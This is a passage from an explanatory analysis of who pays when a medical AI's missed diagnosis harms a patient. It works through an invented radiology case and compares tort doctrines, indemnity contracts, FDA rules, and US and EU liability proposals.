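Many states combine the two. In Texas, a defendant is generally liable for the whole award only if it bears more than 50% of the fault. That would not help this patient, because only the radiologist is above 50%, and the radiologist has no more money. California generally applies joint and several liability to economic losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings, but not to pain and suffering.

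The patient therefore has a financial reason to oppose putting most of the blame on the radiologist. If the jury instead assigned 60% to the hospital and 15% to the radiologist, the radiologist would owe only $0.3 million. All three could then pay in full, and the patient would collect $2 million even under several liability. A moral crumple zone can thus harm the patient as well as the clinician if the clinician has too little insurance to pay their share of the damages.

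If the patient proved apparent authority, the hospital would be liable for the radiologist's negligence and would have to cover the $0.2 million that the radiologist could not pay. This patient would then recover as much as under joint and several liability.

The learned intermediary rule can also reduce what the patient collects. Suppose it defeats the warning claim and the other claims against the developer fail too. If the jury divides fault between the radiologist and the hospital in the same proportion as before, the radiologist's share rises to 80%, or $1.6 million, and the hospital's to 20%, or $0.4 million. Under several liability, the patient would then collect $1.4 million instead of $1.8 million. Under joint and several liability, the patient would still collect $2 million, but the hospital would have to pay half of it.

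These calculations leave out damages caps and settlements. Many states cap part of the damages in malpractice cases, and a cap that protects the radiologist and the hospital may not protect a software company. Patients also often settle with some defendants before trial, as the families in *Lowe* and *Taylor* did with the hospitals.

### Indemnity clauses and the dispute over AI agents

The hospital and the developer may have agreed before the injury, in an indemnity clause, that one will pay the other's liability. If the hospital has indemnified the developer, the hospital pays the developer's $0.5 million as well as its own $0.3 million, a total of $0.8 million, and the developer pays nothing.

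The clause does not bind the patient, who never signed it, so the patient can still sue the developer and collect from it. The developer then seeks reimbursement from the hospital. The table shows how much of the $2 million each party ultimately pays under different combinations of rules, in millions of dollars.

| Situation | Radiologist | Hospital | Developer | Patient collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
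| Everyone can pay | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Radiologist has $1 million, several liability | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| The same, but the hospital answers for the radiologist | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Radiologist has $1 million, joint and several liability | 1.0 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 2.0 |
| Radiologist has $1 million, several liability, hospital indemnifies developer | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Radiologist has $1 million, joint and several liability, hospital indemnifies developer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

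In the last row, the hospital pays half the damages although the jury found it only 15% at fault. A hospital's lawyer should therefore check whether the clause covers harm from the developer's own negligence. Many courts enforce a clause that does so only if its wording is clear. The hospital should also ask its insurer whether its liability policy excludes debts it took on by contract.

A hospital might reasonably accept a larger share of the liability if the AI prevents enough injuries. The *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* gives an example in which doctors, hospitals and developers are each liable for a third of 150 injuries, or 50. An AI then cuts the injuries to 60, but the hospital becomes liable for two-thirds of them, which is 40, or 10 fewer than before. If the AI cut injuries only to 90, the hospital would be liable for 60, or 10 more than before. The hospital therefore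 needs good evidence of how well the AI works before it signs a contract that increases its share.

Developers can also indemnify their buyers. Digital Diagnostics, which makes an autonomous eye-screening system, carries malpractice insurance and assumes liability for injuries the system causes. Accepting liability can show buyers that the company expects few errors.

Hospitals and developers now disagree about who should be liable for AI agents, which can carry out a series of tasks with little human direction. Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI told Tanner that in most states healthcare providers are liable when something goes wrong with an AI tool. Hospitals are especially worried that an agent could act outside their protected systems and expose patients' private information. Anderson thinks Doctronic's malpractice policy may be a sign that technology companies will accept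 part of the liability, particularly for semi-autonomous systems.

Doctors also have an interest in the contracts, and the American Medical Association's new liability framework targets vendors' indemnity clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026).

More money is at stake in these contracts when no clinician reviews the output. If an AI agent had cleared the scan alone, no radiologist would take 60% of the fault, and the hospital and the developer might have to divide the whole $2 million. Under the same indemnity clause, the hospital would pay all of it, however the jury divided the fault.

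## What the rule gives developers reason to do

Verdicts and contracts determine who pays for a missed bleed, and the prospect of paying affects what each party does beforehand. A developer has less reason to spend money on preventing injuries if it expects the reviewer to pay for them.

### Two tests for who should pay

The law professor Guido Calabresi argued that liability should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) proposed that courts ask which party was better placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on that comparison. That party then pays for the harm, so it has a reason to get the comparison right.

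Judge Learned Hand set out an older test in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Under the Hand formula, a party is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected harm the precaution would prevent, or B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. A court using the Hand formula has to work out whether the precaution was worth taking, while under Calabresi's test it only has to decide which party should have worked that out.

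Both tests are harder to apply when several parties could have reduced the risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a book on the technology, law and economics of AI, warns that exempting any one of them from liability encourages that party to spend too little on safety. It adds that the human supervisor who approves the last step can be liable while the designer of the component that caused the error is not.

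### A $6 million fix

Suppose the developer can halve the AI's misses in the invented case, from 20 a year to 10, by collecting more scans of thin bleeds and retraining the system. A developer with many customers would spread the cost of this fix among them. This hospital's share is $6 million a year.

The hospital could instead have a radiologist read every cleared scan in full. At an assumed $300 an hour, the 1,580 extra hours would cost less than $500,000. Suppose slower reports, longer stays in the emergency department and extra recruitment bring the total to $5 million a year.

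We also assume that every bleed missed by both the AI and the radiologist costs $2 million and leads to a successful claim. At the catch rates used earlier, 16 patients a year are harmed under hurried review and four under full reading.

| Arrangement | Patients harmed | Cost of injuries | Cost of prevention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried review, no fix | 16 | $32 million | 0 | $32 million |
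| Hurried review with the fix | 8 | $16 million | $6 million | $22 million |
| Full reading, no fix | 4 | $8 million | $5 million | $13 million |
| Full reading with the fix | 2 | $4 million | $11 million | $15 million |

Full reading without the fix is the cheapest arrangement, so on these figures the hospital is the cheapest cost avoider. The Hand formula leads to the same conclusion, because a full reading of each cleared scan costs about $255 and prevents about $1,220 of expected harm.

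The fix is worth its price only if the review stays hurried, in which case it prevents eight injuries worth $16 million. If the radiologist reads every scan in full, the fix prevents only two injuries worth $4 million, because the radiologist would have caught most of the other bleeds anyway. A developer can therefore have a good reason to spend less on accuracy when a reviewer really checks its product's output. The problem arises when the review is nominal and the developer still spends as if it were real.

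If the losses are divided as the jury divided them earlier, the radiologist bears 60%, the hospital 15% and the developer 25%. Under hurried review, the fix then saves the developer a quarter of $16 million, or $4 million. That is less than the $6 million it costs, so the developer will not pay for it. The developer's share would have to exceed 37.5% for the fix to save it more than it spends. If the learned intermediary rule and its other defences eliminate its share, the fix saves it no money.

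The hospital has the same problem. Full reading prevents 12 injuries that would cost $24 million, but at a 15% share the hospital saves only $3.6 million by spending $5 million. It would need a share of about 21% to break even. Both precautions are worth more than they cost, but neither party has a financial reason to take the one it controls.

These figures assume that each party keeps paying its percentage of whatever injuries remain. A court might instead decide that a developer that had made the fix was no longer at fault. The developer would then save its whole $8 million share of the original $32 million, and the fix would be worth buying. But it would have to guess in advance how much accuracy a court would demand. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025) explain in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* that this is hard because courts may struggle to set the right standard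 in a fast-moving field or to observe how much a developer invested. Under the same favourable assumption, the hospital would save $4.8 million, which is not quite enough to justify the expense.

Concentrating the loss on the hospital works better. If the patients prove apparent authority, the hospital is also liable for the radiologist's 60%. Its share rises to 75% and full reading saves it $18 million, which gives it a strong reason to drop the ten-second limit. An indemnity clause in the developer's favour has a similar effect, because it raises the hospital's share to 40% and its saving to $9.6 million. In this example, protecting the developer does little damage if the loss moves to the hospital, but much more if it moves to the radiologist.

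A small share of liability mainly discourages expensive improvements, so the developer still has reason to take cheap precautions. For example, marking the 510 scans closest to the AI's threshold for a full reading would prevent six injuries worth $12 million. This would save the developer $3 million, so it has reason to add the marks if they cost less than that.

### When few injured patients sue

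All of this assumes that every harmed patient brings a claim. If only one in ten does, the fix saves a developer with a 25% share $400,000 instead of $4 million. Even a developer that paid every successful claim in full would save only $1.6 million, so it would have no financial reason to spend $6 million on the fix under any division of fault. A hospital with a 75% share would also lose its financial reason for full reading, which would save it $1.8 million but cost $5 million.

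Low claim rates are plausible. A patient whose bleed was missed may never learn that it was visible on the first scan, or that an AI had cleared that scan. Most states also require a patient suing a manufacturer to show that a reasonable and safer design existed, which Stanford HAI considers technically difficult when the patient can see little of how the AI works. The scarcity of AI lawsuits that Richard Anderson reported is consistent with low claim rates. If developers seldom face a claim, it matters less whether they bear 15% or 50% of the fault.

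### When the loss falls on the doctor

The radiologist has the strongest financial reason to want full readings, which would save them $14.4 million in liability a year if they bear 60% of the fault. But the hospital sets the schedule. And a radiologist with $1 million in insurance and savings can't lose more than that, so liability above $1 million gives them no extra reason to be careful.

*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) describes a junior doctor in a similar position. Her busy emergency department tells her to use an AI and to trust it as more accurate than the average cardiologist. The AI gives a 76% probability to the wrong diagnosis, and she follows it. She may be negligent under ordinary principles, but Holm and colleagues argue that her working conditions "set up" the mistake, and making her pay would not change those conditions.

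An employer may even prefer to keep doctors' liability low enough that they don't check the AI's answers too carefully. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (Xiao, 2026) models an online clinic that chooses how many doctors to employ and what share of each loss they bear. The doctors can confirm the AI's answer in five minutes and be right 90% of the time, or make their own diagnosis in ten minutes and be right 95% of the time. Each error costs $2,000. Doctors choose the slower method only if they bear more than 60% of the loss. The clinic does best by setting their share at 40%, because it needs only five doctors instead of nine when they use the faster method.

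Xiao chose these numbers to illustrate the model, not to estimate how real clinics behave. In the model, the clinic prefers independent diagnosis once an error costs more than about $3,500, partly because it pays whatever the doctors do not. A hospital that bears only 15% of each loss has much less reason to prefer it.

Liability on doctors can still affect the developer if the doctors are free to stop using its product. In *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, Luan, Singh and Dai (2026) modelled a 2024 federal rule that forbids healthcare providers receiving federal money from discriminating through clinical algorithms. In the model, a doctor is liable if they follow wrong advice from an AI that is less accurate for a disadvantaged group of patients. A little liability makes doctors consult the AI less often for that group. As liability rises further, the developer makes the AI more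 accurate for those patients, and doctors start using it for them again.

So moderate liability can reduce how much AI helps patients without making the AI any better. The stronger effect also depends on the doctor being free to refuse the software, and the ten-second radiologist is not. In that invented case, the developer has to satisfy the hospital, which is its customer.

### Calling the software an adjunct

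If a reviewer reduces the developer's liability, the developer has a reason to mention one in all its documents. In *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, the law firm Hogan Lovells advises companies that they could reduce litigation risk by making clear in marketing and training that their AI is an "adjunct" to independent medical decision-making. An adjunct supports a clinician's decision without replacing it, and labeling a tool as one costs much less than a $6 million fix. The firm also recommends contract terms like the one that helped HeartWise.

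The advice to label the AI an adjunct is sound if clinicians really use it that way, and the label may discourage some of them from relying on it too heavily. The label is a problem when the workflow contradicts it, for example if the manual calls the AI an adjunct but sales staff promise that sign-off will take nine minutes a day. The developer could use the promise to win the contract and the manual to defend itself in court, though a patient could also use the promise to help prove that the developer knew the review was nominal.

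It is harder to say how often companies sell speed while requiring sign-off. Xiao writes that online platforms often justify AI by saying they can serve more patients when doctors rapidly confirm its recommendations, and that the doctors carry much of the legal risk. That matches the prediction, but Xiao gives no count of such platforms. Hogan Lovells' advice shows that lawyers see a benefit in the adjunct label, but it doesn't show how many clients adopt the label or whether it accurately describes their products.

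### The exemption for clinical decision support

A developer can also use the clinician's role to avoid federal regulation. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 removed some clinical decision support software, which helps clinicians make decisions about patients, from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA does not review exempt software before it goes on sale. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

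1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives support or recommendations to a healthcare professional, not to a patient.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

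The fourth condition puts a version of the learned intermediary's role into federal law. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 6 January and replaced on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the condition. Under the guidance, developers should describe in plain language how they built and tested the software, what data they used, and how it performed in clinical studies. Clinicians should be able to tell whether the data represent their patients and whether accuracy varies between groups. The software should also flag missing or unexpected information about the individual patient.

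Software for urgent decisions does not meet the fourth condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. The agency reasons that automation bias increases when someone has to act quickly. A patient's lawyer could make the same argument about a radiologist who has ten seconds for a review, since it is hard to accept that this is enough time if an emergency doctor has too little.

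Lawyers differ on how much the new guidance changed. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes a more hands-off approach that lets companies sell more products without review, while Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. The FDA did relax its position on software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. It now intends to leave such software alone if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, although National Law Review points out that the guidance does not explain how the agency will judge this. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency moved the restriction on urgent decisions from the third condition to the fourth.

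Lawyers advise companies to design for the exemption. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* tells developers that want to stay outside device regulation to follow the FDA's clarifications and, above all, to invest in labels and screens that support independent judgment. That investment also helps clinicians, because a doctor who can see which guideline the software used and which test results were missing has a better chance of catching an error.

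The fourth condition is weak because it concerns what the developer intends the software to make possible. A developer can supply everything a careful reviewer would need and sell the product to a hospital where nobody has time to read it. Under the guidance, some developers may need to test whether users can understand the information, but they need not measure how many errors clinicians catch in practice. Developers do face some constraint on their marketing. According to Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, a product's intended use and marketing still determine much of the regulatory risk, so a company that advertises software as a replacement for clinical judgment could lose the exemption.

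The scan-reading AI cannot qualify for the exemption, because it analyses CT images. The FDA's list of regulated products includes software that examines images to tell a stroke caused by bleeding from one caused by a blockage. A program that recommends a dose of apixaban may qualify, because the exemption can cover advice that follows a drug's current FDA-approved labelling, provided the doctor can check where the advice came from. The exemption would be hard to extend to a language model that invents guideline text, because the doctor would have no real source to check.

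A developer gives up little in court by choosing the exemption, because most regulated AI cannot rely on preemption either. *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026) reports that 96% of more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices reached the market through premarket notification. The exempt developer avoids even that review and can still argue that the clinician was a learned intermediary.

### Why the rule may do less damage than this suggests

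The learned intermediary rule gives developers a reason to disclose weaknesses because it protects them only if their warning is adequate. In the invented case, reporting that the AI misses 16% of thin bleeds would cost far less than retraining it, and could defeat the warning claim. The RISE Act, a federal bill, would similarly protect developers in exchange for disclosure. But once the developer has disclosed the miss rate, the rule gives it no further reason to reduce it. Pressure to do so has to come from the design claim or from customers.

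Defenders can also argue that protection keeps useful products on sale. On the earlier estimates, if liability drove the developer out of the market, this hospital would miss about 39 more bleeds a year than it does with the AI and hurried review. The developer would pay damages for the bleeds the AI misses and get no credit in court for the ones it finds. It would owe $8 million a year at a 25% share and $32 million at 100%. If the hospital paid less than that for the software, the developer would lose money on a product that prevents much harm.

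This is a serious argument against making the developer pay for everything, and it has support from economists who doubt the value of product liability more generally. Hylton (2013) cites a 2010 article by Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, who concluded from a cost-benefit analysis that the case for product liability is weak for a wide range of products. John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in defense of product liability. Polinsky and Shavell relied partly on regulation and market pressure to keep products safe, but for medical AI, regulation is a weak substitute for liability when the FDA exempts some products and clears most of the others by comparing them with earlier devices.

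Market pressure might still correct the developer's incentive through the price. The $6 million fix would save the developer $4 million and the hospital $2.4 million, a total of $6.4 million. If the developer made the fix and charged the hospital $2.2 million more, each would be $200,000 better off. But if one harmed patient in ten did not sue, the joint saving would fall to $5.76 million, less than the fix costs.

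Some economic models support the price argument. Chopard and Musy found in *Market for Artificial Intelligence in Health Care and Compensation for Medical Errors* (2022) that the quality of competing AI systems did not depend on how doctors and developers divided the damages. In *Optimal Liability Rules for Combined Human-AI Health Care Decisions* (2025), they found that the right level of care could result either from making the physician fully liable or from combining strict liability for developers with fault-based liability for users. Obidzinski and Oytana found that full liability for the user works well if the user judges the AI's accuracy correctly, because the user then pays more for a more accurate system.

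That condition may not hold. In the 2022 model, doctors can observe an AI's quality before they buy it, but the experiments on automation bias suggest that people often trust AI too much. If the hospital believes that one cleared scan in 1,960 has a missed bleed, when the true figure is one in 980, it will value halving the misses at half its true worth, and the $2.2 million price rise will look like a bad deal.

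Obidzinski and Oytana found that when users overestimate accuracy in this way, moving some liability to the developer can help, but not always, because a more accurate AI may make its users less careful. They also note that a developer without competitors has no reason to correct its customers' overconfidence, while one with competitors might want to correct what customers believe about the competitors' products.

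Insurance could help if insurers charged developers less for safer systems, such as an AI with a lower measured miss rate on thin bleeds. But insurance can also weaken the effect of liability. The empirical studies that Chopard and Musy reviewed in 2022 found no significant link between liability risk and the quality of hospital care. Chopard and Musy suggest that one explanation may be that doctors are fully insured and a claim does not raise the premium of the doctor involved.

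Hospitals can also bargain with developers over liability. Stanford HAI recommends licensing contracts that make developers carry a fair share of the liability and override disclaimers that shift it to users. In an interview with Medical Economics (2025), the law professor David Simon urges health systems to ask about validation data and risk-sharing before they adopt an AI. At least one developer, Digital Diagnostics, has promised to accept liability for its eye-screening system.

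Good contracts depend on detailed records. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* argues that liability can give an AI's provider the right incentives if the medical record is detailed enough to distinguish the AI's errors from other causes of harm, such as the natural course of a disease. Otherwise, the best result may be impossible to achieve. For the missed bleed, a useful record would include the AI's score for the scan, the software version and how long the radiologist spent on the scan.

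A single hospital would also struggle to check a promised miss rate. Reading 1,000 cleared scans in full would take about 83 hours and reveal roughly one missed bleed, too few to tell a good system from a bad one. The developer can combine results from every hospital it supplies, so a hospital that wants to pay for accuracy should make access to those results a term of the contract.

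## Statutes and proposals that would move the liability

A hospital with little bargaining power may never get a developer to accept liability by contract. Lawmakers could impose that liability by statute, and several have tried, though one of the American bills would protect developers further. The proposals differ on who pays for an injury and under what conditions. Most barely address a reviewer who signs off on the AI's output without really checking it.

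### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* on 12 June 2025. It would make AI developers immune from civil liability for their products' errors when a "learned professional" uses the product to serve a client. Learned professionals include doctors, lawyers, engineers and financial advisers.

This immunity is much broader than the learned intermediary rule. The bill defines an error as a false or incomplete output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm, or as a failure to do something the product is presented as able to do. Reporting "no bleed" on a scan that shows one fits either definition. Because the immunity covers errors and not one type of claim, it would probably block the patient's strongest claim, which is the one over design, as well as the claim for failure to warn.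 It would also override state law, giving most medical AI developers a federal defence similar to the one premarket approval now gives the makers of a small minority of devices.

In return, the developer must publish a model card and a model specification before deployment and keep both up to date. The model card describes the training data, the test methods and results, the intended uses and the known limits, and must be at least as rigorous as the cards of the developer's industry peers. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behaviour. For a language model, these include the system prompt, the hidden text it receives before a user's question. The developer may redact trade secrets unrelated to safety, but must justify each redaction in writing.

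The bill was clearly written with language models in mind. A scan-reading AI has no system prompt, but its threshold for clearing a scan might count as one of the "configuration instructions" that the developer must publish. Publishing the threshold would help hospitals compare products.

The developer must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations and failure modes. Limiting this duty to known problems favours a developer that never looked for them, whereas strict liability in California also covers risks that the developer could have discovered. The model card partly makes up for this, because a developer that reports only an overall miss rate may not qualify for immunity if competing developers report a separate rate for thin bleeds.

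The developer has 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering an important new failure mode. If it learns on 1 March that the AI misses 16% of thin bleeds, it has until 31 March to disclose this, and a patient harmed on 20 March cannot use the missing disclosure to defeat the immunity. At 20 misses a year, the AI would miss one or two bleeds at this hospital during those 30 days.

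A developer that misses the deadline loses its immunity only if the delay caused the injury. If the radiologist never opens the documentation, the developer can use the unread-warning defence that succeeded in *Motus*.

The immunity does not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct, and patients could still sue for fraud or knowing misrepresentation. A fraud claim like the one in *Sampson* would therefore survive. But the immunity does cover ordinary carelessness, so a developer that set the threshold too low because it did not think hard about the consequences would be immune.

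### Whether the bill requires real review

The RISE Act sets no minimum review time and does not require anyone to record how reviewers work or measure how many errors they catch. Only its definition of a learned professional bears on nominal review. Under that definition, the person must have specialised training, hold a licence, owe clients a duty of care and exercise "independent professional judgment when using tools, including artificial intelligence products".

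A developer would read this as describing a type of person. On that reading, this radiologist qualifies because radiologists as a profession exercise independent judgment, no matter how little time the hospital allows. The Washington Supreme Court took a similar view of doctors in *Dearinger*.

The patient would answer that "when using tools" refers to what the professional did with this tool. On that reading, a radiologist who signs after ten seconds did not exercise independent judgment about the AI's result, so no learned professional used the product and the developer has no immunity. This reading is better because the licensing and duty-of-care requirements already describe the type of person, and the fourth requirement would add little if every licensed professional met it automatically. But the bill does not settle the point, and the first patients to raise it would have to pay for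 the litigation.

The developer's knowledge matters less under the RISE Act than under section 6(d)(2) of the *Restatement*. A developer that knows about the ten-second limit keeps its immunity unless the patient wins the argument about judgment or proves recklessness, which generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk. Usage records showing thousands of ten-second signatures would help prove recklessness, especially if the developer's sales staff had promoted that speed.

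The bill also has a less obvious gap. It defines a client as someone who "engages the services" of the professional and relies on that professional's advice, but the patient in the invented case went to a hospital and never met the radiologist. A patient's lawyer would certainly raise this gap, though a court might decide that the hospital engaged the radiologist on the patient's behalf.

### The argument over the RISE Act

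*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025) argues that developers face legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that standards vary by state, which discourages investment. Under the bill, professionals would keep their existing duty to verify an AI's output and stand behind their advice. Lummis says the bill does not give developers blanket immunity, because they must disclose enough for professionals to choose their tools sensibly.

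The RISE Act's disclosure requirement would be a benefit. The learned intermediary rule requires a warning only to clinicians, while the Act would make test results public, so researchers and rival companies could check them too. A radiologist who is free to choose between products and reads every scan in full would be better informed than they are today.

But the argument depends on responsible use, which the bill's text does not clearly make a condition. Disclosure does little to help a radiologist who has ten seconds per scan and no say in which AI the hospital buys.

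The bill would also remove most of the pressure that design claims put on developers to improve their products, because an immune developer would save nothing in damages by doing the retraining considered earlier. Supporters can reply that hospitals would compare published miss rates and buy the better product. This is plausible for miss rates that appear on a model card, but only if hospitals care about injuries even when they may pay only a small part of the damages.

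The bill was to take effect on 1 December 2025, but Congress has not passed it. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee on the day Lummis introduced it. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Lummis did not seek re-election in 2026, so someone else would have to sponsor any new version.

### The AI LEAD Act and California's AB 316

A rival Senate bill would instead move liability toward developers. Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court for defective design, failure to warn and breach of an express warranty. Patients would no longer have to persuade each state's courts that software is a product. The bill would also restrict contract terms that unreasonably limit developers'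 liability.

The AI LEAD Act has no immunity for professional use like the RISE Act's, so a reviewer would matter mainly as evidence. The developer could argue that its design was reasonable because a radiologist would check the result, and the patient could answer that the developer should have foreseen that radiologists would sign off in a hurry. A hospital that deliberately used the system contrary to its intended purpose could be liable as if it were the developer. If the manual required a full reading of every cleared scan, the ten-second limit might be that kind of misuse.

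Martin Hilbert, who studies algorithms at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, that courts around the country are already concluding that AI companies are responsible for what their systems do, and that "you can't just hold the end user responsible". The decisions on medical software support this less firmly, because the court in *Lowe* only sent the claims back for trial and the developer in *Sampson* defeated the negligence claim.

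California has already made a more modest change. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This applies to hospitals and clinicians as well as developers, so a hospital that let the AI file scans without a radiologist could not use that defense.

AB 316 does not determine who pays, because a defendant may still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame someone else's negligence. The developer in the invented case would not want to call its AI autonomous, because its best defence is that a human was in charge. AB 316 does not limit that defence, even if the human had only ten seconds to review the output.

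### The European Union's new product liability rules

The European Union has taken an approach closer to that of the AI LEAD Act. Its revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product and the developer as its manufacturer. An injured patient must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless.

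A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable uses, including some kinds of misuse. According to the directive's introductory text, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A good warning to the radiologist would therefore be relevant but would not end the claim, whereas it can under the learned intermediary rule.

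The directive also deals with the difficulty of proving what went wrong inside an AI. A patient who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. American patients can already obtain much of this before trial, so the duty changes more in Europe than it would in the United States.

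The court must presume that the product was defective if the developer does not hand over the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. Once a product is shown to be defective, the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of that defect. A brain injury after an AI misses a bleed would probably count as typical damage.

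A further presumption helps the patient when the technology is unusually complex. If the patient still faces excessive difficulty proving a defect or a causal link after disclosure, but shows that it is likely, the court must presume it. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance by showing that this patient's bleed was untreatable by the time of the scan.

Article 13 is the most important provision for nominal review. If a defective product and a third party's conduct both contributed to the damage, the third party's role does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient. The developer therefore cannot reduce the award by blaming the radiologist for a ten-second review or the hospital for its schedule, though it can try to recover part of the money from them afterwards. Only the injured person's own fault can reduce the award, and a patient sent home with a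 missed bleed has usually done nothing wrong. The developer also cannot exclude its liability to the patient by contract.

Having a reviewer can still affect whether the product counts as defective. A developer might argue that people are entitled to expect less of an AI designed for a radiologist to check. Courts consider foreseeable use, so this argument is weaker if radiologists often sign off in a hurry and the developer knows it.

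One objection is that a developer may have to pay first for harm caused by a hospital's poor staffing, and bears the loss if the radiologist cannot repay their share. Developers could then charge European hospitals more or refuse to sell to badly staffed ones. Such refusals would be welcome to some extent, because they would give someone other than the radiologist a reason to care about the schedule. The objection is stronger for small developers, which have little power to inspect a large hospital.

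AI products that were on the market by 9 December 2026 generally remain under a 1985 directive that did not mention software, though a substantial update may bring an older system under the new directive. Each country's own law still governs claims that a hospital or radiologist was careless. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on fault-based AI claims but withdrew it in 2025.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

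The European Union's AI Act regulates how companies design and use AI, not who pays for injuries. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Medical AI is high-risk if it is a device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. This would normally include software that checks CT scans for bleeds.

The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and override it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, a term the article uses. A separate provision requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

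These rules cover most of what a real review requires, but they do not set a minimum time. A hospital could comply on paper by assigning a qualified radiologist who has the power to overrule the AI. A patient could argue that ten seconds is not "effective" oversight, or that time is part of the support a reviewer needs. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, lawmakers required at least two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but they set no such rule for medical AI.

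European data protection law comes closer to describing a real review. As Holm and colleagues explain, people have a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and official guidance applies this to decisions about access to health services. Human involvement counts only if the review is meaningful, which means the reviewer must have the "authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. The ten-second radiologist has the authority and competence but can hardly consider all the data. A patient's lawyer could cite the guidance as an official account of what human review involves, although it is not about injury claims.

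Article 14 could eventually help patients claim compensation too. If a court treats it as a mandatory safety rule and a patient proves that the developer broke it, the court would presume under the directive that the product was defective. An AI that let radiologists approve scans without opening them would be a good candidate for this presumption, much like the ordering screen in *Lowe*.

That help will arrive almost 20 months after the new liability rules begin. Article 14 was due to apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027, but amendments that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 move the date to 2 August 2028. Until then, patients will have to rely on other safety requirements, such as those for medical devices generally.

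### What doctors, hospitals and device makers want

American doctors want protection of their own. The American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest physicians' group, published a liability framework in October 2026. On its website, the AMA describes it as a call for clear accountability that protects patients and supports "trustworthy, responsible innovation".

The framework gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities. The AMA argues that doctors should not have to "stand between clinical AI and patient harm" when so much of the technology's development and deployment is outside their control, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). This argument almost directly rejects the learned intermediary's role, which assumes that a doctor is in control.

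In November, the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws protecting physicians from liability when an AI they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that the policy would make hospitals, insurers and technology vendors responsible for harmful errors caused by a particular AI they require. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance.

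The AMA gives the example of an AI that recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The physician may have no way to check the information behind the recommendation. Legal and medical experts raise a similar concern about triage, where an AI might misjudge how urgent a case is without the attending doctor knowing. In both situations, a malpractice claim would be against someone who had little chance to prevent the harm.

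The policy has a weakness when review is only nominal. If the manual requires a full reading, a radiologist who signs after ten seconds has not used the AI as intended and could lose the protection, even though the hospital imposed the time limit. The provision on required use would help, because it puts responsibility on the organisation that required the AI. Legislators would have to decide which provision prevails. The most sensible rule would protect a radiologist whom the hospital prevented from reading the scans, but not one who had enough time and chose to skip them.

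The AMA represents the physicians its proposal would protect, and it has wanted similar protection for some time. In comments on the White House's AI action plan, it supported limits on physicians' liability for AI errors and asked for liability to be "appropriately apportioned". It also warned that worries about liability make physicians hesitant to adopt AI. The AMA and Lummis each expect adoption to increase if the law protects their side, so they use the same argument to support opposite conclusions. When the AI and the physician both contribute to the harm, the law can't protect both sides unless the hospital or the patient absorbs the loss.

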